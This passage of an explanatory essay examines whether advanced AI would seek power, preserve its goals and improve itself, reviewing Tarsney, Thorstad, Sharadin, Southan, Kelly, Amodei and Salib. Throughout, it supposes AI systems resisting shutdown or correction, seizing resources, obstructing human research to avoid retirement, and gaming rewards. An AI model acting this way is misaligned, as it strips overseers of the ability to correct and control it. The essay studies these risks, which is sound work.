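He adds that "more likely" need not mean "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. A bias towards acts that happen to harm people could be just as slight.

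### When power can be ranked

The most careful defence of the thesis, though a partial one, is Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, which branches at each of the agent's choices and each chance event, and ends in outcomes. From any point in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of "lotteries", or probability distributions over the outcomes. It has more power at one point than at another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries there.

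Tarsney then gives the agent a random utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by the agent's standards. He assumes very little about how the function is generated. Swapping the numbers between outcomes must produce an equally probable function, no range of utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of these numbers.

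Tarsney proves that if the agent can go to a position where it could do everything it could do elsewhere, and more, it is more likely to go there than not. If the better position extends the agent's range in every direction, it will almost certainly go. This is because, whatever the agent's preferences, it could improve on the best lottery available from the weaker position by going to the stronger one and shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

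Money, energy and computing power give an agent more options of nearly every kind. Survival nearly always adds options too, because a living agent can do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it were dead. Free information never removes options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney therefore defends several items on Bostrom's list that Gallow rejects, but only when the agent gives up nothing to get them.

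Most real choices involve giving something up. Tarsney tries looser definitions of power to cover these choices, then proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will do. His example works with three or more outcomes. With four, one position ("veto") lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another ("boost") lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. The table shows each position's expected utility for two agents.

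| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that objects to only one outcome wants protection from it, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. Neither position is simply the more powerful one, so we can't predict which an agent will choose just by assuming it will seek power. We also have to know something about what it wants.

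### When almost everything is within reach

This gap in the ranking matters less as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every agent that maximises expected utility ranks absolute power at least as high as anything else, because it lets the agent bring about its favourite outcome. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more if future AI agents have a good chance of gaining such power. It predicts little if they live among many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet private life.

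This affects how much goals matter compared with intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent values near-absolute power at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and its present situation at s, and that an attempt succeeds with probability q. It will try if q is greater than s. Suppose also that agents with different goals have values of s spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then 5% of agents try if q is 5%, half try if q is 50%, and 95% try if q is 95%. Goals therefore make the most difference to whether agents of intermediate strength try, since hardly any weak agents do and nearly all very strong ones do.

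Greater ability could therefore eventually make an agent's goals matter less to whether it seeks power. This is the best argument in this area for the view that intelligence decides most of the outcome. But q depends on other people's defences as well as the agent's intelligence, and the even spread of s is only an assumption. If developers could make agents that were nearly always content with their situation, few would seek power even if q were 95%.

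The convergence also ends once an agent has power. It then uses that power for its final goals, which can still differ widely from other agents' goals. Tarsney allows that an agent with good enough values might use its power benignly. One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does come at least partly at the expense of another's, and this would probably be the case between people and a superintelligence with strange goals.

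### Wanting money and robbing a bank

In stating the thesis, Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to pursue from what would help it, and Gallow objects to this step. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad makes the same distinction, and also distinguishes pursuing something from pursuing it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. An argument that AI will end in catastrophe must show that AI will pursue power to that degree, and evidence that power is useful does not establish this.

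For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek control of the whole world. He doesn't think this is only because people expect to fail, since most find the prospect unappealing.

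One common argument that machines would go further is that their makers will accidentally give them the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that small errors are likely. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he points out that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons.

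A defender of the original argument can accept Thorstad's distinction and still be worried. In the bank example, only his scruples stop him from robbing the bank. Someone who wanted money, had no scruples and was certain to escape would rob it. The example therefore shows that a machine with values like Thorstad's would hold back, which few people doubt, but not that a machine will have such values. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it knows what a decent agent would say, but as Dung argues about superintelligence, a machine can have moral knowledge without being moved by it.

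A very capable machine would also need stronger scruples than people do. Hardly anyone has ever had a safe opportunity to take over the world, so we have little evidence that human restraint would hold when people have one. Near-absolute power also supplies some of the "degree" that Thorstad finds missing, because an agent that is far from satisfied and doesn't mind what happens to people has no obvious reason to stop at a moderate amount of power. Thorstad shows that the usual arguments don't establish catastrophic power-seeking, but not that it is improbable. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent having power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough to worry about.

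This reply succeeds as a reason for caution, but it requires dropping the claim that almost any goal leads to seeking power. It predicts that goals without strong enough scruples lead to dangerous behaviour in a machine that can act this way without being stopped or punished. The main question is then how often training produces such goals, and neither side can answer it with a theorem. Tarsney acknowledges this, since he offers no argument that the goals of actual AI agents will be close to random.

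### Small wants and the fear of losing

Even a machine without scruples might not seek power if its goals are modest. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin gives the example of buying a stick of gum at the corner shop, where he is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. He argues that many goals are like this, so it is false that extreme resources serve almost any goal better than moderate ones do.

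Sharadin thinks the impression that almost any goal leads to seeking power comes from leaving out half of a comparison. Whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. But he will rarely have to choose between the two, so this is no reason to avoid him. Similarly, extreme resources are better than none for almost any goal, but that is alarming only if a machine has to choose between them. Guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income could prevent this. Sharadin thinks a danger that was supposed to arise whatever machines want should not be so easy to remove, though he doesn't claim that safety requires such a scheme.

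Bostrom has a reply, using the example of an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification, so it can use more resources to check again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent loses nothing by checking and has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. Sharadin's shopper might likewise spend the rest of his million making sure the shop doesn't close.

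Whether this happens depends on whether the extra effort has even a small downside for the agent. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt about its paperclips, and each check halves the doubt. If each check is as bad, by the agent's own standards, as a 0.01% chance of failure, it will stop after the sixth. If checking has no downside, it will go on forever. In Gallow's example, a machine wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. That goal itself creates a downside, since gathering resources would only delay the milk.

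Bostrom expects some resources to become much easier to acquire. Once a superintelligence can build a probe that copies itself, a single launch could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material to defend it. Modest goals therefore do little to limit power-seeking in an agent that always maximises, though they limit it strongly in one that is disposed to stop when things are good enough. Two equally intelligent machines that both want 32 paperclips could differ in this part of their temperament, so that one would stop at 99% certainty that it had succeeded while the other would take the planet apart to build better measuring instruments and become more certain.

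Risk aversion is a less reliable restraint, because it holds a machine back less as greater ability improves its chance of success. Suppose a machine securely controls 10% of the world's resources and could gamble them on getting the rest, losing everything if it fails. If twice the resources are always twice as good by its standards, it will gamble whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If the value of resources rises only with their square root, it needs a chance above about 32%. At 99%, it would gamble with either set of values.

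Caution can even motivate an agent to seek power. The easily pleased agent in Tarsney's example is happy with nearly every outcome, so it mainly wants to avoid the one it dislikes. If that outcome is being switched off, the agent has a reason to control anyone who might do it. A machine that dislikes danger to itself could therefore be more dangerous to people than one that doesn't care whether it survives.

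Impatience makes seeking power less attractive. Suppose a machine can have a benefit now, or spend ten years accumulating resources and then have twice as much. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, the delayed benefit is worth 1.81 times the immediate one, so it accumulates resources. If it discounts by 10% a year, the delayed benefit is worth only 0.70 times as much, so it takes the immediate one. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources is about patient agents, whose discount factor γ is close to 1. Patience, usually a virtue in people, would make a long campaign for power more attractive to a machine with bad goals.

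### Whether a rational agent keeps its goals

All these restraints depend on the machine continuing to want what it wants now. Bostrom thinks it would usually try to preserve its goals, for the same reason that Dung's paperclip-maker does. Gallow's model supports this view. In Gallow's simplest case, Sia can keep her desires and later choose between a and b, or change her desires and be certain to get a. The three possible results are a with her current desires, b with her current desires, and a with new desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

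Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The kind of rationality at issue requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she has the goal and paints. On the second day she stops, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't neglecting the means to any goal of hers. They argue that she never fails to achieve a goal that she has at the time.

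Rhys Southan defended the argument in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, where several critics raised much the same objection. They said Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and can see that there won't be one unless she presses it. In their view, keeping the goal is itself a necessary means to achieving it. Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claimed only that dropping the goal isn't irrational, and did not predict that machines would do so.

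The disagreement is partly about what having a goal involves. One commenter distinguished two ways in which an agent could evaluate its future:

Σ V_now(s_t) or Σ V_t(s_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, and V is how good that state is by the agent's goals. In the sum on the left, the agent judges every future moment by its present goals, so it will normally protect them. In the sum on the right, it judges each moment by whatever goals it will have then, so it would want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy, if it could, and might end up as idle as anything Boyden imagined. Southan and his co-authors hold that an agent can have a goal for its own sake without caring whether it keeps that goal. They don't assume that agents judge the future in the second way.

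The critics are right about any agent that acts because it wants the wall to be blue, since on the first day it already wants the wall to be blue on the second day too. Southan and his co-authors are right that an intelligent agent need not have goals of that kind. The commenter thought developers would probably build machines that protect their goals, because people do this and current AI systems seem to do it a bit as well. Southan found this plausible, but observed that it is a prediction about particular machines, whereas the thesis was supposed to cover any superintelligence, however alien.

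People who fear power-seeking machines usually count goal preservation among the dangers, because a machine with bad goals would resist correction. A machine that cared about people, or was content with 32 paperclips, would have the same reason to resist becoming ruthless or greedy. But if Southan and his co-authors are right, such a machine could give up its restraint without making a reasoning error.

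## What can be discovered by thought alone and what needs the physical world

Whatever a machine's goals are, it has to work out how to achieve them, and reasoning alone helps more with some questions than with others. A mathematician can prove a theorem by reasoning from axioms. To find out whether a compound damages the liver, a chemist has to test it on a liver, or on something that behaves like one, and wait for the results.

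An online essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, asked why nobody had seen a program teach itself chess from nothing but the rules. A commenter later replied that a program had now done this by playing against itself. This was possible because the rules of chess are complete, so a game between two copies of a program is real chess, and the program can gain experience as fast as its processors allow. The essay's example of social skills better shows why some learning needs the outside world. A simulated human mind with an internet connection would need a lot of feedback from other people to learn seduction, and they would respond only at human speed.

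### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody, however clever, could work out how the human body works just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Researchers have to run many experiments, and the contradictory results lead to more experiments. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Kelly says that even physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

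Kelly argues that simulating the cell would not avoid the wait, because a simulation can run faster than the real cell only by leaving something out. Researchers would then have to check that the omission didn't matter, which they can do only at the speed of the real cell. A simulation that left nothing out would run more slowly than the cell itself.

But a good simplification can be worth many times the effort of checking it. Astronomers ignore almost everything about the Moon except its mass and motion, and they can predict eclipses centuries ahead. We don't yet know how much of a cell can safely be left out of a model, and a more intelligent mind might be better at working that out. Kelly also overstates the point with the collider example, since physicists may have missed something in the data they already have.

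Kelly expects AI to speed up science significantly, partly because an alien sort of mind would ask questions that no human would. But he disputes the idea that many discoveries would come within a day or a year of such a mind's arrival.

### What intelligence runs short of

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tries to estimate how large the acceleration would be. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He finds it implausible that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days, and just as implausible that it would add very little.

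Amodei takes his approach from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He asks what would be scarce if intelligence were abundant, and suggests five things.

| Limit | Example | How intelligence might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace | New methods that replace animal experiments with work on cells |
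| Lack of data | Physicists have many theories but too few collider results to choose between them | Building a bigger collider sooner |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict the motion of three orbiting bodies far ahead in the general case | Better measuring tools in biology, but very little in chaotic systems |
| People | Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials | Improving the trial system |
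| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No way round |

Amodei expects these limits to hold intelligence back less over time as it finds ways round them. He thinks that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are often tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

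*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* gives luck a much larger role in discovery. It compares intelligence to a searchlight for finding things that nobody knew to look for. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may be further away still, so more intelligence might not speed up discovery.

Amodei has more evidence on his side, but it could be explained in other ways. Scientists who succeed once tend to get better laboratories and students, which helps them succeed again. Biologists also spent part of those 25 years on experiments that revealed what the bacterial system does, and a genius in 1990 would have had to run them too.

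Amodei has since revised one part of his forecast. In a 2024 footnote, he predicted that AI's ability to build better AI would have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because other factors would eventually limit it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this ability. AI research may be easier to accelerate than biology because its experiments run on computers, although computing power limits how many can run at once.

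His forecast for medicine has hardly changed, as one would expect if laboratory work and testing in patients limit the speed of progress. He still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, but he now counts from the present, not from the arrival of powerful AI as he did in 2024.

### How errors outgrow a forecast

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster knows a storm's position to within 1 km, that the error doubles every day, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches about 1,000 km. Ten doublings turn 1 km into 1,024 km, so the forecast is good for ten days. A superintelligence with instruments a thousand times as precise would start with an error of 1 metre and get 20 days. If it improved its instruments another thousandfold, to 1 millimetre, it would get 30. The general rule is

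useful days = D · log₂(E / e)

where e is the error at the start, E is the largest tolerable error and D is the number of days in which the error doubles. Because of the logarithm, each thousandfold improvement in measurement adds the same ten days. More computing power adds nothing once the forecaster's calculations are already more precise than the measurements.

Chaos limits how far ahead a machine can predict, but a machine often needs only short forecasts because it can keep watching and correcting. A cyclist stays upright in the same way, correcting each wobble before it grows without foreseeing every bump in the road. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that depends on a precise chain of events over many months, but a much smaller one to a goal that a machine can pursue step by step.

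### A ten-year project with six years of trials

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four of thinking and six of trials. If thinking is a fraction p of the original time, and a machine does it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors. Here p is 0.4.

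| Speed of thinking | Total time | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times as fast | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| 100 times as fast | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
| Instantaneous | 6 years | 1.67 |

The project would take at least six years no matter how fast the thinker was. Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed, so a vastly superhuman thinker would finish it only slightly sooner than a moderately superhuman one.

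The formula gives the time for one project, not the number that can run at once. With enough laboratories and volunteers, a hundred projects could produce a hundred new drugs in six years. Amodei relies on such parallel work because he thinks many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology do not depend on one another. When projects do depend on one another, the waiting times add up, so three in sequence would take 18 years even if thought were instantaneous. For this reason, he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one.

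### Getting by with fewer trials

So far the six years of trials have stayed fixed, but a better thinker would also run fewer unnecessary trials. If half the trial time went on drugs that a better understanding of the disease would have ruled out, three years of trials would be enough. With instantaneous thinking, the ten-year project would then take three years, a gain of about 3.3 times. Halving the trials while people went on thinking at their usual speed would cut the project to seven years, a gain of 1.43 times. The two improvements together therefore achieve much more than either alone. A tenfold gain would require cutting the trials to one year, even with instantaneous thinking.

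Better drugs would help too. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a large number of patients. A statistical rule of thumb shows how large:

patients in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary between patients. A trial needs about 400 patients per group if d is 0.2 and about 25 if d is 0.8, so a drug that works four times as well can be tested on a sixteenth as many patients.

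Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. He thinks AI may soon replace some of the slow steps, for example by predicting whether a drug is toxic instead of testing it on several animal species. Regulators can also move much faster when a treatment clearly works. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

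Making a trial smaller doesn't always make it much shorter. Doctors can recruit 25 patients sooner than 400, but if the treatment is supposed to slow ageing, they still have to wait for the patients to age. Amodei admits that scientists could double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years without yet knowing it. A blood test that reliably tracked ageing would shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that it was reliable.

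Yudkowsky thinks a strong mind could make do with far less data than scientists normally use. In his essay *That Alien Message* (2008), he claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. People needed centuries of astronomy and physics to arrive at that hypothesis.

The answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so 27 such answers can single out one hypothesis from about 134 million (2²⁷). Human scientists rarely learn this efficiently, because most of their observations fit many of the hypotheses they are considering. They probably miss a good deal in the data they already have.

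But an observation helps to choose between two hypotheses only if they predict different things. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict almost exactly the same fall for an apple, and no webcam could detect the difference. Yudkowsky accounts for this by claiming only that the machine would be considering general relativity, not that it would prefer it to Newton's theory. Three frames of a falling apple also look the same whether or not a new compound damages the liver. A strong mind may need very little data to think of the right hypothesis, but it still needs data that would rule out the others.

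AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives some support to both sides. Amodei points out that it did much better than decades of careful physical modelling had. It learned from more than 100,000 measured protein structures. The data contained far more information than people had extracted, but laboratories had to spend decades collecting it first.

### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

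Mathematics should be the easiest field for pure thought. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results came with proofs that a computer can check.

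The 372 groups amount to about 9% of the problems posed. This isn't the model's success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Still, the model probably failed to solve many of the problems in the time it had, even in a field that needs no laboratory.

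On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. He and Claude had worked on it for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later.

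Proofs need checking much as drugs need trials, and checking used to be slow as well, because human referees can take months or years to review a major result. With Lean, computers do this work too. For a proof like this, p in the formula is close to 1, meaning that faster thinking speeds up nearly the whole project.

The slow part is now for people to understand and accept the proof. Techno-Science reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in his own proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the problem, but under its rules at least two years must pass and mathematicians must generally accept the proof before it will consider paying.

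Medicine moved much more slowly. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026) announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico found with AI. Phase 3 is usually the last and largest stage of testing before approval. According to the announcement, the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, roughly ten thousand times as long as the three hours of computing behind OpenAI's average result. A more intelligent AI could design a better drug but could do little to speed up this trial, because doctors have to see what happens to the patients' lungs.

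The rentosertib case supports what Kelly and Amodei say about delays imposed by the physical world. It is much weaker evidence about how many trials a superintelligence would need, because the AI that helped find the drug was nothing like a superintelligence. Researchers would have to compare the success rates of many drugs found with and without AI to learn whether it reduces the number of trials. Faster discovery could also lengthen the queue for approval. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that AI would find drugs so quickly that the approval process would jam.

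### Who chose the problems

People chose all of these problems. OpenAI picked the 4,000 it gave its model and decided which answers to publish. The Free Press Journal reports that the company was extending its tests because the model had outgrown the existing ones. Insilico picked a lung disease. Mathematicians had regarded the Riemann hypothesis as important for more than a century before Alpöge took it up. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he steered the project towards a promising approach. Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics.

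These successes show how much intelligence can do once someone has supplied a goal. They are not evidence that the same systems would have studied prime numbers or lungs without being given a goal.

Claude made many choices while working toward the proof, such as which arguments to develop, but these were choices about how to reach a goal. The choice of goal, such as whether to spend six weeks on prime numbers or on lung disease, depends on what the chooser cares about.

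Amodei told Patel that making models smarter may bring diminishing returns, because once they have solved human biology they can go on to harder and more obscure mathematics, but "nothing after that matters." Someone who cares mainly about health might well agree, but a number theorist might not, and neither would Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to calculate more digits of pi.

How much an agent gains from intelligence also depends on its goal. A superintelligence that cared only about proving theorems could get most of what it wanted as fast as its processors could run. An equally intelligent machine that wanted to end disease would spend much of its time waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond to treatment. A superintelligence that wanted to eat cheesecake might perfect its recipe quickly, but it couldn't travel to other galaxies faster than light.

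How much the human limits among Amodei's five would slow an AI depends partly on its temperament. He says that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get results sooner. A careful and honest machine would run full trials, ask for consent and report side effects, while a ruthless one could save time by experimenting on people without telling them. If the ruthless machine wanted a poison rather than a medicine, it would not need to show that the product was safe. Rules that protect patients therefore slow a conscientious machine more than one that can evade them. Physical limits would apply to both, since neither could make a cell divide much faster or send a signal faster than light.

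## Whether a capable AI would improve itself

An AI with the ability to improve itself would still need a reason and the resources to do so. It might change its own code or build a more capable successor, as the machines in Good's argument do. Its reason might be a wish of its own or an order from someone else. The resources are mostly chips, electricity and data.

AI is quickly gaining the skills it would need to improve itself. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours.

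Reproducing a result is easier than deciding what to investigate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Bostrom counts greater intelligence among the instrumental goals that most agents would share, so he would expect nearly any AI that could improve itself to have a reason to do so.

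### The bender and the caster

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that the usual reasons for people to fear advanced AI are also reasons for an AI to fear building a more capable one. Either maker may fail at alignment, which means making the new AI's goals and behaviour match what its maker intends. Salib imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a stronger one to collect steel. The new AI starts taking apart the computers its maker runs on, and when its maker tries to disable it, it destroys its maker.

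The obvious remedy is to give the successor the same goal. An AI's objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, is a piece of code, so the AI could copy it exactly, which nobody can do with human values. But if the formula rewards an AI only for paperclips it makes itself, the copy will reward the successor only for the successor's paperclips, and the two will compete for the metal to make them.

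The AI could try to avoid this by using a single formula to score both systems together. Salib thinks this would fail too, because a system doesn't necessarily learn to pursue what its formula rewards. It may learn to pursue something that went along with the reward in training, as happened with the agent that collected keys instead of opening chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

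Suppose the first AI earned its rewards by bending metal into paperclips, and now cares about bending. It trains a successor with the same reward formula. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is faster, earns large rewards and comes to care about casting. The successor is an improvement according to the formula, since it makes more paperclips, but it is very bad for the first AI because it will use up metal that the first AI wanted to bend. The first AI might try to destroy the successor, and the successor, expecting this, might strike first. The first AI therefore does better not to build it.

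Salib compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people want food and sex, and learning about evolution doesn't change that. Few would agree to stop minding starvation in return for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

The metal-bending AI can't simply copy its goal into a successor either. Training spreads an AI's real goals across billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to read those numbers well enough to pick the goals out. The AI could make exact copies of itself, but if each copy wants to maximise the metal that it bends itself, every copy is a competitor. Salib regards running on faster chips as a limited, low-risk form of self-improvement. But the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

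The economist Joshua Gans had earlier used a formal economic model to examine whether an AI would have an incentive to improve itself. Gans assumed that an AI could improve itself only by building narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it could not solve the alignment problem. Salib considers both assumptions debatable, and his own argument allows for other kinds of self-improvement and for an AI that eventually solves alignment.

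### Six orders and a plateau

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its own goals. These abilities could arise in six different orders.

| Order in which the abilities arise | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, seeing the risk, alignment | Improves itself at first, then pauses until it solves alignment | Moderate |
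| Self-improvement, alignment, seeing the risk | Improves itself without a pause | High |
| Seeing the risk, self-improvement, alignment | Holds back until it solves alignment | Low |
| Seeing the risk, alignment, self-improvement | Holds back until it has the other two abilities | Low |
| Alignment, seeing the risk, self-improvement | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, seeing the risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

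Salib ranks three abilities by difficulty and expects the easier ones to arise first. He thinks the easiest is seeing the risk of self-improvement, which requires an AI to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement requires the same knowledge, along with expertise in machine learning. Alignment is the hardest, because there are many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Human abilities fit the same ranking. Most people who have watched *Terminator 2* can grasp the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

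This makes the third row of the table the most likely. Salib therefore predicts that when AIs reach roughly human level, progress will level off for a while, at least if the AIs have any say. People and AIs would then be working on the same unsolved problem with about the same ability, so people would have a fair chance of solving it first.

He also considers the possibility that he is wrong and alignment is easier than self-improvement. In that case, people should soon be able to align AI, since they can already improve it. This is reassuring only if alignment is about as hard for people as for an AI.

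The ranking also has a gap, because an AI can understand that a successor might have other goals and still not be deterred. Many people who build AI understand the danger to themselves and continue anyway, which Salib attributes partly to competition between them.

### Could an AI align its successor?

An AI has some advantages over people in building a successor. It can copy itself, change the copy slightly, and compare the two on thousands of questions. If the successor starts as a copy, most of the original's goals may carry over even though nobody can read them. The AI can also make small changes and undo them when something looks wrong.

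If these advantages are large, an AI may find alignment easier than people do, contrary to what Salib assumes. But a successor would be more capable than the AI trying to align it, and might pass that AI's tests without sharing its goals. The difference would then show only when the successor faced a situation the tests hadn't covered.

A small risk of error also adds up over generations. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing the original goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations. The Decoder reports that Anthropic similarly worries that if AI fully improves itself, rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lose control.

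An AI doesn't need to be certain that a successor would share its goal before building one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI would achieve 1 unit of what it wants by staying as it is, 5 by building a successor that shared its goal, and 0 by building one that didn't. If it maximises its expected result, it will build the successor when it thinks the chance that the successor would share its goal is above 20%. A more cautious AI might require 90%. If the maximising AI expects its makers to retire it soon, so that staying as it is would achieve only 0.1, it will build the successor at any chance above 2%.

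Companies retire old models when better ones arrive. Salib treats this as a further reason for AIs to obstruct human research. But an AI that couldn't obstruct it would have little to lose by building a successor of its own, even a badly aligned one.

### Would it care?

The metal-bending AI cares what its successor wants because it wants metal bent in the future. An AI whose only goal was to make a training program run faster by Friday would have no reason to care what the resulting model wanted. An AI that wanted whatever its users wanted would care about its successor for their sake, and might be glad to be replaced by a better one. If Southan and his co-authors are right about goal preservation, even the metal-bending AI could give up its goal without making a mistake in reasoning.

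Salib expects most AIs to care about their own achievements, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. That is plausible for a robot that bends metal, but less clear for a language model, which learns much of what it knows from human writing. Szeider's agents sought neither upgrades nor more time when they were left without a task. This is weak evidence, but it gives little support to the view that AIs will want to improve or that they will dread being replaced.

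The restraint Salib describes therefore works best on an AI that has lasting goals of its own and is determined to protect them. Most people would rather not build such an AI. An obedient AI with no stake in the future would be less dangerous in other ways, but it would do nothing to slow the building of its successors.

### The motive can belong to a company

The most serious objection to Salib's forecast is that an AI with no wish to improve itself can still help build a better AI because a company told it to. Salib defines self-improvement as requiring an AI that acts on its own goals, so he excludes such cases, but he calls them a serious danger.

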